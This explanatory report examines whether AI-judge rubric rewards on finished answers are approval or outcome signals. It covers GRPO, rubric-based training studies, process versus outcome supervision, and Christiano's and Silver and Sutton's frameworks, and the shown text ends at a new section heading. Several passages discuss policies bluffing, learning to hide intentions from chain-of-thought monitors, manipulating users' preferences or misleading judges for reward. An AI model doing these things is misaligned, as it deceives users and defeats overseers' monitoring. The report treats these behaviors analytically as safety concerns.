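# Are AI-judge rewards on finished answers approval signals, outcome signals or a third kind?

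## What is an AI-judge reward on a finished answer, and how does it train a model?

An AI-judge reward is a number, computed from one language model's grades of another model's work, that developers use to train the second model. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text by predicting the next word or word fragment, one at a time. Developers use AI judges for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice or writing a short story. The judge receives the finished answer, usually with a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns grades. Ordinary software combines the grades into the reward, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly.

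The kind of signal this score provides is debatable. It resembles an approval signal because it rests on a judgment of the work, made without waiting to see what the work leads to. It also resembles an outcome signal because the judge checks, one at a time, for features that a good result should have. The two descriptions lead to different expectations about what a model will learn from the score, and which one fits depends on the details of how the score is computed.

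### Why reinforcement learning needs a score

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Reinforcement learning is one of the main tools developers then use to shape its behavior. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks set by a developer, and a reward function scores the attempts (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

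The policy picks each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The developer samples several answers, scores them, and adjusts the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. At this stage, the policy learns what the developer wants only from the scores, so nobody has to show it a correct answer.

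One established way to score answers is to train a separate model, called the reward model, on human preferences. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains the reward model to predict their picks. The reward model then scores the policy's new answers, more of them than any group of raters could read. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models need many comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting quirks. A reward model also gives a score without explaining it.

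Mechanical checks don't need raters. For an arithmetic problem with a known answer, a program compares the policy's final number with the right one. For a coding task, it runs the code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has worked very well in mathematics and programming. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that a pass or fail on the final answer gives no information about the quality of the reasoning that produced it.

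No program can test a model's reply to a patient's question about two medicines, because many different replies would be good, and a correct reply can still be incomplete or impossible for the patient to understand. A doctor could rate the reply, but a training run needs ratings for a very large number of replies. Gunjal and colleagues describe using a rubric with an AI judge as a "middle ground" between pass-or-fail checks and preference rankings. Developers also use rubrics where a mechanical check exists. The survey cites work that got better results from combining mechanical checks on closed problems with rubric rewards on open-ended questions than from using either alone.

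### One reward, step by step

Suppose that a patient who takes warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache. Warfarin slows blood clotting and ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely, so the combination can be dangerous. The case is an invention, and so are its rubric and its scores:

- states the bleeding risk (+5)
- advises asking the prescriber first (+3)
- uses plain language (+2)
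- recommends a dose without caution (−4)

The rubric writer gives positive weights to things the answer should contain and negative weights to things it should not. The size of each weight reflects how much the writer thinks that point matters. In this example, a warning about bleeding counts for more than twice as much as readable prose.

For most training runs, the rubric has to fit the particular prompt, since a rubric about warfarin doesn't help grade an answer about a rash. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. But expert time is expensive and a training set may hold tens of thousands of prompts, so developers often have a strong language model write the rubrics instead. That model commonly works from a reference answer, which is an answer to the same prompt that the developers accept as good. The cheapest option is to use one generic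 rubric for every prompt, with criteria such as "the response is concise".

The judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade. It receives the prompt, the policy's answer and the grading criteria. During training, the policy normally receives only the prompt, so it cannot work through the criteria one by one. Over many updates, the score moves it toward the kinds of answer that satisfy such criteria.

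For each criterion the judge returns a yes or a no, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write as 1 or 0. For a negative criterion, a 1 means that the answer has the fault. Judges make mistakes, some more often than others. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models, using answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of verdicts. It accepted a criterion that the majority rejected in 10.3% of cases and rejected one that the majority accepted in 6.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger and more expensive model, agreed on 92.1%. If errors were independent, GPT-4o-mini would agree with the majority on all four criteria of a rubric like the warfarin one only about 47% of the time (0.829 to the fourth power). The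 majority vote is a better standard than a single candidate's verdicts, but Mahmoud and colleagues say that they do not treat it as the truth.

Software then turns the verdicts into one number. Mahmoud and colleagues use this formula:

R = (sum of the weights of the positive criteria met + sum of the absolute weights of the negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. In the warfarin rubric, the absolute weights add up to 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. Suppose an answer warns of "an elevated risk of gastrointestinal haemorrhage", tells the patient to consult the prescriber before taking anything, and recommends no dose. It meets the first two criteria, fails the third, on plain language, and avoids the fault in the fourth. It therefore scores 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 points, for a reward of 12/14, or about 0.86.

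The formula gives an answer credit for faults it avoids, so a reply of "I can't help with that" earns the 4 points for not recommending a dose, and perhaps the 2 for plain language. An answer scores zero only if it recommends a dose and meets none of the other criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues use a simpler formula, which divides the total weight of the criteria met by the sum of all weights. This only works if every weight is positive. With the −4 included, the warfarin weights would add up to 6, and the answer above, which earns 8 points, would score 8/6, more than 1. Gunjal and colleagues therefore phrase negative criteria positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", and give them positive weights. If the fourth warfarin criterion becomes "avoids recommending a dose without caution (+4)", both formulas give 12/14.

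Gunjal and colleagues also observe that a mechanical check is a special case of their formula. If a rubric has one criterion, "the final answer matches the known answer", with weight 1, the weighted sum is 1 or 0. The algebra holds because the formula takes each verdict as given, whether it came from a program that compared two numbers or a language model that read a paragraph about bleeding.

### From the score to the policy's weights

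A score of 0.86 does not by itself tell the training algorithm whether to make an answer more or less likely. That depends on what else the policy could have written. The most common solution in rubric training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the scores of the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

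advantage = (the answer's score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose that the policy produces four answers to the warfarin question.

| Answer | What it does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | States the bleeding risk and sends the patient to the prescriber, in technical language; no dose | 12/14 | 0.59 |
| B | The same as A, in plain language | 14/14 | 1.18 |
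| C | Sends the patient to the prescriber in plain language; no dose, but no mention of bleeding | 9/14 | −0.29 |
| D | Names the bleeding risk in technical language, then recommends an ordinary dose with no caution attached | 5/14 | −1.47 |

In fourteenths, the mean score is 10, and the four answers differ from it by 2, 4, −1 and −5. The squared differences average 11.5, so the standard deviation is √11.5, or about 3.39. Dividing each difference by 3.39 gives the last column.

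The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to raise the probability of the words in A and B and lower the probability of those in C and D, in proportion to the advantage. A built-in limit keeps any single update from moving the probabilities too far. The updated policy then answers the next batch of prompts. No single update teaches it that warfarin and ibuprofen are a bad combination, but thousands of updates over many prompts make it more inclined to mention interactions, name the prescriber and write plainly.

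Because the advantage is relative, the same answer can get a different advantage in a different group. Answer C gives safe advice but gets a negative advantage because two of the other three answers scored higher. In a group with three answers like D, it would have been the best, and the algorithm would have reinforced it. If all four answers get the same score, good or bad, the algorithm learns nothing from the prompt.

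Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the rubric's weights. Suppose that three of the four answers score 14 and the fourth loses 2 points for its technical language. The advantages are 0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth. They would be the same if the fourth had instead lost 4 points for recommending a dose without caution. When only one answer in a group differs from the others, the size of the difference cancels out, so a lapse in style, dangerous advice and a mistaken verdict by the judge all lead to the same correction. The weights matter again when answers differ in several respects at once, as in the table, and in versions of the algorithm that leave out the division. The denominator in the reward formula also cancels, so 12 points and 12/14 lead to identical updates, but the denominator lets people compare scores across prompts with longer and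 shorter rubrics.

### What *Rubrics as Rewards* did and found

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested the method in medicine and science, with about 20,000 training prompts in each. Rubrics by human experts are scarce in these fields, so the researchers had OpenAI models write them, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. For each prompt, the model turned a reference answer from the source dataset into criteria that a grader could check one by one without further information. Each criterion was labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The design called for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, but the average was only 7.5.

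One of their medical rubrics shows how much the score depends on the reference answer. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full deficit as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents and recommends about 150 as a cautious first dose. An answer earns 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. An answer that argued reasonably for a first dose of 250 would presumably lose the 5 points for the recommendation, because the writer of the reference answer has already decided the right dose and the judge only checks for agreement with it.

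The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. It produced 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy using the resulting rewards. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and software computes the weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. At 7.5 criteria and 16 answers, the judge gives about 120 verdicts for each prompt, which helps explain the appeal of cheap judges. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, including the labels, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge weighs the criteria internally, so a developer has no list of verdicts to explain why an answer got a 7.

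For comparison, they also trained policies on judges without rubrics. One judge received only the prompt and the answer and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. Another also received a reference answer and rated on the same scale.

Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in the ICLR conference version of their paper, report that the best rubric method beat the plain overall rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% improvement takes a score of 24 to about 31. The best method was the implicit one, in which the judge reads the rubric but still gives one overall grade. The explicit weighted sum, which the formula describes, also beat the untrained policy, but Gunjal and colleagues found its fixed weights brittle and hard to tune. A generic rubric for all prompts did worse because it left out criteria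 specific to each question.

The 31% gain on HealthBench is weaker evidence than the much smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained policies on HealthBench, so some of the 31% may reflect a policy that had adapted to that particular judge. GPQA-Diamond questions have known answers and are scored almost entirely by matching a letter, so a judge's preferences can hardly account for the gain there.

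A further experiment by Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others, which already had rubrics written by physicians.

| What the policy learned from | Score on the 1,000 test prompts |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, with no reward | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
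| A judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The largest step in the table, from 23.9% to 31.7%, comes from giving the judge a reference answer without a rubric. Turning the reference answer into a rubric adds about 4 more points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed the rating with a reference answer, but the gap is 0.3 points, and they give no error margins for these scores. A fairer reading is that much of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a good answer looks like, and that a rubric does this somewhat better than a reference answer. Physicians' rubrics and rubrics that a model derived from reference answers led to nearly the same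 score, which suggests that developers can do without the physicians' rubrics, which are more expensive.

When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that mark some criteria as more important than others, the score on the same test rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the negative criteria did not change the score. They suspect that models are poor at writing negative criteria, since doing it well means anticipating the mistakes a policy will make. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so a broad list did help.

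Rubrics also made the choice of judge matter less. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained with rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, while policies trained on plain overall ratings scored between 0.220 and 0.254. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge, which makes sense if checking for a specific statement is easier than assessing a medical answer as a whole.

### Where rubric rewards came from

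Rubric rewards grew out of earlier attempts to replace human raters with written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, a model compared pairs of answers against a short list of general principles, and its preferences replaced those of human raters in training a reward model for harmlessness. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, were closer to a checklist. OpenAI's researchers broke the desired behavior on safety-related requests into small propositions, such as whether a refusal contained a brief apology or a judgmental remark. They had a language model grade each one and added a weighted sum of the grades to the score from an ordinary reward model. Meanwhile, rubrics for individual prompts were spreading as a way to test finished models, with HealthBench the best-known medical example. *Rubrics as Rewards* combined the two approaches by giving each prompt its own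 rubric and using the grade on that rubric as the entire reward, in fields where a good answer depends more on expertise than on manners.

### What the judge receives and what it does not

Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Users often see only the answer. Many developers also hide the reasoning from the judge, so that the reward depends only on the finished answer.

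The reason is that developers also monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehavior, which depends on the model writing down what it is actually doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. Suppose that a policy working on the warfarin question writes in its reasoning that it does not know whether the two drugs interact but will sound confident anyway. A monitor can catch that. If a judge also grades the reasoning and marks it down for the admission, training makes the admission rarer but not necessarily the bluffing, because a policy that bluffs without mentioning it scores as high as one that has stopped bluffing.

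OpenAI has made the precaution a guideline. On September 28, 2026, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines on the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the recommendation does not show that every developer, or OpenAI in every run, has followed it.

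OpenAI disclosed that it had already broken the rule by accident, giving graders access to the private reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines the evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability and mostly supports OpenAI's analysis. So a limited exposure may do little measurable harm, but this does not show that judges can safely grade reasoning routinely.

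When the reasoning is hidden, a judge that sees only the finished answer cannot tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites researchers who wrote rubrics to penalize spurious steps in mathematical solutions. A pass-or-fail check on the result would miss these steps. A judge can apply such a rubric only to steps it receives, so the policy has to include them in the answer.

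Hiding the reasoning from the judge does not fully shield it from training. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole output and uses it to adjust the probability of every word the model produced, including the private reasoning before the answer. Reasoning that tends to precede high-scoring answers therefore becomes more common whether or not the judge saw it. Hiding the reasoning removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good to a grader, but some indirect pressure remains. Reinforcement learning can also increase a model's ability to control what appears in its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Because of this and gains in what models can work out without written reasoning, OpenAI's researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning, though they describe their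 measures of both abilities as imperfect proxies.

The judge also has no information about what happens after the answer. It grades the text as soon as the policy produces it, and in most training runs nobody acts on the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, took its prompts from existing collections of medical and scientific questions, so when GPT-4o-mini graded an answer about sodium bicarbonate, no patient was going to receive the dose.

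## What do "approval" and "outcome" mean as names for a training signal?

AI researchers use "outcome" in two senses. In outcome supervision, a developer scores only the result of the policy's work, rather than each step as in process supervision. "Outcome" can also mean the measured consequences of someone using the work, as opposed to approval, which is a grader's judgment of the work before anyone uses it.

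Suppose an AI judge scores a reply about taking warfarin with ibuprofen. The reward is an outcome signal if the name describes what is graded, since the judge sees only the finished reply, but an approval signal if it describes what determines the score, since the judge assesses the reply before any patient has read it. Two people can therefore agree on how the reward works and still name it differently.

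### Scoring the steps or the result

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early experiment on process and outcome supervision, reported in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with whole-number answers. A program checked the answers, but the researchers had no reliable program for checking the reasoning, so human annotators marked it.

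They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the policy gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning contains at least one mistake. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A policy gave the right answer, 12, after reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day", so its solution counts toward trace error only.

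Under process supervision, the policy learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Under outcome supervision, it wrote many solutions to each problem, a program kept those with the right final answer, and the policy trained on them. In some versions, a reward model then helped choose the best of 96 solutions at test time.

| How the policy learned | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
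| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions, with a reward model choosing | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, with a reward model choosing | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model that learned from step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of supervision gave similar final-answer error, although checking answers needs only a few tokens of human labeling per problem and imitation needs hundreds. They differed in reasoning errors. Uesato and colleagues report that reinforcement learning directly against final answers had a trace error of 12.4% at best, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method.

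The 12.4% error rate is for policies that were given only five worked solutions, in their prompt. A policy that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had an error rate of 3.7% when a reward model chose among its solutions. This fits the researchers' explanation, since imitating human solutions is itself a form of process supervision, but it also means that training on final answers did little damage to reasoning that was already sound. The error rates are also noisy. The 12.4% is an average over annotators, and it would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both annotators agreed on it and 22.8% if one was enough.

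Another finding from Uesato and colleagues complicates the distinction. They trained a reward model only on outcome labels, which recorded whether a solution reached the right answer. Yet its step-by-step predictions agreed with human labels for correct reasoning 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer and compare. When they trained a policy with this reward model instead of a check on the final answer alone, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

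So the labels used to train a grader do not determine what it learns to check. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behavior can help produce a highly rated result. For example, users may report more satisfaction when an assistant manipulates them.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on the same effect. Its reward model writes its reasoning about a solution, labels each step, and gives a verdict on the result. Only the verdict is rewarded, and the step labels receive no direct supervision. At test time, developers can use the labels to grade reasoning. The argument for the method is that if a model has to track which steps are valid to predict the result, rewarding correct predictions will also favor careful checking of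 steps. That condition may not hold for a medical reply, where a judge could learn to predict physicians' ratings from the reply's tone or length.

### When a model's judgment became "outcome supervision"

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used "outcome supervision" for a signal much closer to a judge reward. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. They trained reward models and tested how well each one picked a correct solution from many candidates, but did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. The reward model trained on step labels picked correct solutions for 78.2% of the test problems, well ahead of the one trained only on final answers.

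That comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. For a cleaner comparison, Lightman and colleagues labeled the same solutions in three ways and trained smaller reward models on each set of labels. For the first set, their best step-level model graded every step up to the first mistake. For the second, the same model labeled each solution as a whole, marking it correct only if the model put the chance of an error at 20% or less for every step. For the third, a program checked the final answer.

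Step labels produced the best reward models, but single verdicts from a model also worked noticeably better than the answer check, because the model could reject a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues called both the verdicts and the answer check outcome supervision, and were unsure which to compare with step labels. Answer checking was "more explicitly outcome based", but they leaned toward the model's verdicts as the more relevant baseline, on the grounds that right answers from wrong reasoning are unusually common in MATH. They encouraged readers to draw their own conclusions.

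By 2023, a model's judgment of a whole solution could count as an outcome label because each solution received a single label. But Lightman and colleagues' grader read every step before grading the solution, while a judge that grades only finished answers never receives the private reasoning.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, on problems with answers that a program can check. Their percentages are a poor guide to how current policies would respond, though their vocabulary has lasted better.

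### What "outcome reward" means in 2026

Recent papers distinguish outcome rewards from process rewards by how many scores the policy's output receives. *VeriGate* (2026) says that outcome rewards assign one number to the full trajectory, everything the policy wrote or did on a task, while process rewards score the intermediate steps. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) defines the outcome reward as R = r(s_T), where s_T is the state at the end of the policy's output. It defines the process reward as the sum of r(s_t, a_t) over all steps t, where s_t is the state and a_t is the policy's action at step t. Neither formula requires a program to do the scoring. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an outcome reward model scores the complete response, using exact match for mathematics and code and a learned reward model for open-ended tasks. By that definition, the judge's 12/14 for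 a warfarin reply is an outcome reward.

Other researchers distinguish outcome from process by what the grader reads. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) uses a language model as the grader in both conditions. In "outcome-based verification", the grader receives only the final answer and judges whether it is correct. In "process-based verification", it receives the chain of thought and judges whether the reasoning is enough to support a correct answer. Each version returns one verdict, so both would be outcome rewards under *VeriGate*'s definition.

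*Orchard* (2026) also uses "process" for a judge that reads the work as a whole. It trains coding agents, which get a reward of 1 if their final patch passes a hidden set of tests. A test result cannot distinguish a robust fix from a lucky one, so an AI judge also scores the agent's whole trajectory on seven aspects of how it worked, including how it checked its own fix. The judge is instructed to score these as independently as possible of whether the tests passed. An AI judge can therefore supply a process reward or an outcome reward, depending on what the developer gives it to read and asks it to grade.

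A judge reward on a finished answer counts as an outcome reward on either definition, because the judge reads only the result and the policy receives only one score. This is true even if the judge grades each criterion in a rubric separately, since those grades are for features of the finished answer, not the thoughts that produced it.

### Judging in advance or waiting to see

Almost from the start, descriptions of process supervision have mixed in the difference between judgments and consequences. *The spectrum* (2022), a page by Ought, a research organization that helped popularize the idea, describes outcome supervision as training a system on how well it does empirically, and process supervision as judging whether the work is "structurally the right thing to do". For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment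 plan, even though nobody had watched a similar telescope succeed.

Ought's examples do not all fit one distinction. For a business adviser, outcome-based training would reward decisions for the returns they bring, and so for looking good in hindsight, while process-based training would imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight. For a search engine, though, outcome-based training rewards high user ratings of the retrieved documents rather than returns. WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching question-answering system, is somewhere in between because it learned search strategies that led to highly rated final answers. An AI judge's grade resembles both the supervisor's foresight in the business example and the ratings of final answers in the WebGPT example, so Ought's examples support putting it on either side.

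Uesato and colleagues noticed that a person who evaluates a reasoning step might be judging the step itself or relying on an evaluation of what the step led to. In their experiment, the reward model that learned from outcome labels scored every step, but the label for each step recorded only whether the complete solution reached the right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines the score for a reasoning step as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct final answer. In both cases the score is given to a step, but what it should be depends on the final answer.

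### What Christiano meant by approval

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined "approval" precisely in the essay that appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. He imagines an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the shorter version in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action a that maximizes V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider a to be a good action, upon reflection. A goal-directed agent instead has some measure of how good the world is and takes whatever actions it expects to raise that measure.

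Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so Christiano can give him more time than any real supervisor would have, along with powerful computers and many assistants. If Arthur is answering the warfarin question and Hugh is a physician, the rating that matters is the one Hugh would give after an afternoon reading the literature on bleeding, even if in practice he would have skimmed the reply in ten seconds.

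Approval in this sense still takes account of consequences. Christiano says that Hugh should rate an action higher if he expects it to have better consequences. In one of his examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to the best action and a 0 to everything else, Arthur will drive across, since crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Christiano suggests that Hugh should penalize an unsafe crossing very heavily and rate crossing highly only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. The rubric's −4 for recommending a dose without caution similarly penalizes a risky recommendation whether or not this particular patient would have bled.

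Christiano's definition of approval does not fully separate judgment from observed consequence, because it gives the imaginary overseer, Hugh, "the benefit of hindsight". Hugh may therefore know how an action turned out. This matters more in training than in a thought experiment, and MONA, a later training method, explicitly restricts what approval may depend on. This report uses "approval signal" more narrowly than Christiano's hypothetical rating, to exclude hindsight.

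An approval signal, which is part of a training procedure, is also different from an approval-directed agent, which is a system that aims for approval in its choices. Christiano pointed out that an agent selected for earning high reported approval in test cases need not seek approval in general, just as evolution did not make humans reliable maximizers of reproductive fitness. He later came to think that this kind of training could probably produce approval-directed agents, but this has yet to be established. Even if a judge reward is an approval signal, a policy trained on it could aim at something else.

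### What Silver and Sutton meant by grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton distinguish rewards based on judgment from rewards based on consequences. They say that language models typically train on "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good, or picks the best of several, without measuring the effects. The alternative is a grounded reward, which comes from the environment. A health assistant's reward might be based on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and the reward for an agent working on global warming might be based on measurements of carbon dioxide.

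People can supply grounded rewards too, if they report an effect of the agent's action. Silver and Sutton's examples include a user who reports whether a cake was tasty or how bad a headache is. A physician who reads the warfarin reply and gives it 8 out of 10 is prejudging it. A patient who reports the next morning that the headache is gone and that there has been no bleeding is giving a grounded reward, although the report is less expert and may be less accurate. Silver and Sutton write about human experts, but their reasoning also applies to AI judges, because GPT-4o-mini has no more information about the patient's next morning than the physician has.

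Christiano agrees with Silver and Sutton that the main drawback of relying on judgment is that it limits performance. Silver and Sutton say that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Christiano says that the decisions of an approval-directed agent, Arthur, are limited by the weaker of Arthur's ability and that of his overseer, Hugh. In chess, Arthur plays moves that look good to Hugh, which may not be the best ones. They disagree about what to do. Christiano would give the overseer more time and help, because he thinks that mistakes in specifying approval tend to produce an agent that does too little, while mistakes in specifying a goal can produce one that works against its users. Silver and Sutton would replace most of the judgments with measurements. They also predict that training will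 move in that direction, but the distinction between approval and outcome doesn't depend on that prediction.

### An answer key does not observe a consequence

Mechanical checks are often used as an example of outcome rewards, but most of them don't measure anything that happens in the world. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which painkiller a patient on warfarin should avoid, and the answer key lists B, ibuprofen. A program gives the policy a reward of 1 for choosing B. That reward depends only on whether the policy agrees with whoever wrote the key, not on what happens to any patient. If the key is wrong, the policy will learn the mistake.

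Silver and Sutton accept part of this point. They place training a model to match answers "as determined by human experts" in the era of human data, and say it can pass on the experts' errors. An agent trained on expert answers 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by appeal to spirits. But they also praise DeepSeek's work in mathematics for replacing expert data with data the model generated itself. That work rewarded the model for results a program could check, so their distinction does not clearly settle where an answer key belongs.

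Answer keys differ from other mechanical checks. A formal proof checker, like the one that Silver and Sutton's example AlphaProof trained with, tests every line of a proof against fixed rules. It can accept a proof that nobody had thought of, so an expert's opinion does not limit it. Unit tests for software fall between answer keys and proof checkers. They run the policy's code and observe what it does, but a person chose the tests, and passing them does not show that the program will serve its users well.

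Whether a score is a consequence also depends on which system is being trained. Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI language tutor could train on its student's exam results. Even if a program marks the exam against an answer key, the student's score is an observed consequence for the tutor, because it measures the teaching's effect on someone else. If a model takes the same exam itself, its score is only a mechanical check of its answers.

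### Where the judge reward belongs

Which part of the work receives a score is independent of what determines the score, so a table can show the first in its rows and the second in its columns. "Steps" includes lines of reasoning as well as an agent's separate actions, because Uesato and colleagues note that their distinction applies to any sequence of actions. Mechanical checks and observed consequences have separate columns because an answer key has no fixed place in Silver and Sutton's scheme.

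| | Judgment | Mechanical check | Observed consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps** | An annotator marks each line of a math solution as correct or incorrect | A program compares the intermediate numbers in a solution with known values | A health assistant earns a reward for each week's advice from the user's sleep that week |
| **Finished answer** | **An AI judge scores a warfarin reply against a rubric (the judge reward)** | A program matches the final number with an answer key | A patient who followed the reply reports whether the headache went away and whether any bleeding followed |

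The top middle cell is less common than its neighbors. Uesato and colleagues tried a version of it, using an earlier heuristic that labels steps by matching the results of intermediate calculations. The reward model trained on these labels gave a final-answer error of 15.9%, slightly worse than the 14.1% with human step labels. It is hard to imagine what the intermediate values would be for a warfarin reply.

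The 2026 definitions of an outcome reward cover the whole bottom row. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards cover the right-hand column and, depending on the check, part of the middle one. The bottom right cell is therefore an outcome signal in both senses. The judge reward is in the same row but a different column. Switching from human ratings of finished answers to an AI judge's grades leaves the reward in the same cell. Switching from grading reasoning steps to grading finished answers with a judge moves training toward outcomes in the process-supervision sense, but the developer isn't measuring any more consequences than before.

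The table also helps separate arguments for process supervision that people usually make together. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant whose reward is the total satisfaction users report over many conversations. It could get more reward by steering users toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. If a person instead rates each action on its own merits, later changes in the user's preferences do not affect the rating, so training gives the assistant no reason to cause them. Uesato and colleagues present this as an advantage of process feedback, but the advantage comes from the table's column, because a judge that grades a finished reply before anyone reads it also does not reward changes the reply causes later. The reply can still get a high score by misleading the judge, though.

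Process supervision's other main advantage is that it can catch a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. This advantage does depend on whether the grader sees the reasoning, since a grader of finished answers cannot catch a mistake that the policy leaves out of its reply. A judge reward on finished answers therefore has only one of the two safety advantages that people claim for process supervision.

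Some real rewards do not fit into one cell. *Orchard* uses a test result and a judge's view of how the agent worked, which belong in different rows and columns. A judge that compares a reply with a reference answer is close to the mechanical column. One criterion in the sodium bicarbonate rubric that Gunjal and colleagues used is whether a reply recommends about 150 milliequivalents. Checking this is much like matching a number, and most competent judges would agree on the result. Checking whether a reply uses plain language leaves much more to the judge. When a rubric contains both kinds of criterion, their weights determine how much of the final score depends on the judge's discretion.

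The column heading "Judgment" also doesn't specify whose judgment sets the score. In Christiano's definition, it is the judgment of Hugh, the person the agent is meant to serve. In the warfarin example, the rubric writer and the AI judge each supply part of it. Neither is the patient who asked the question, and the developer, whose wishes the policy is also supposed to follow, may never have read the reply.

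## Is the judge's grade a form of approval passed through a model?

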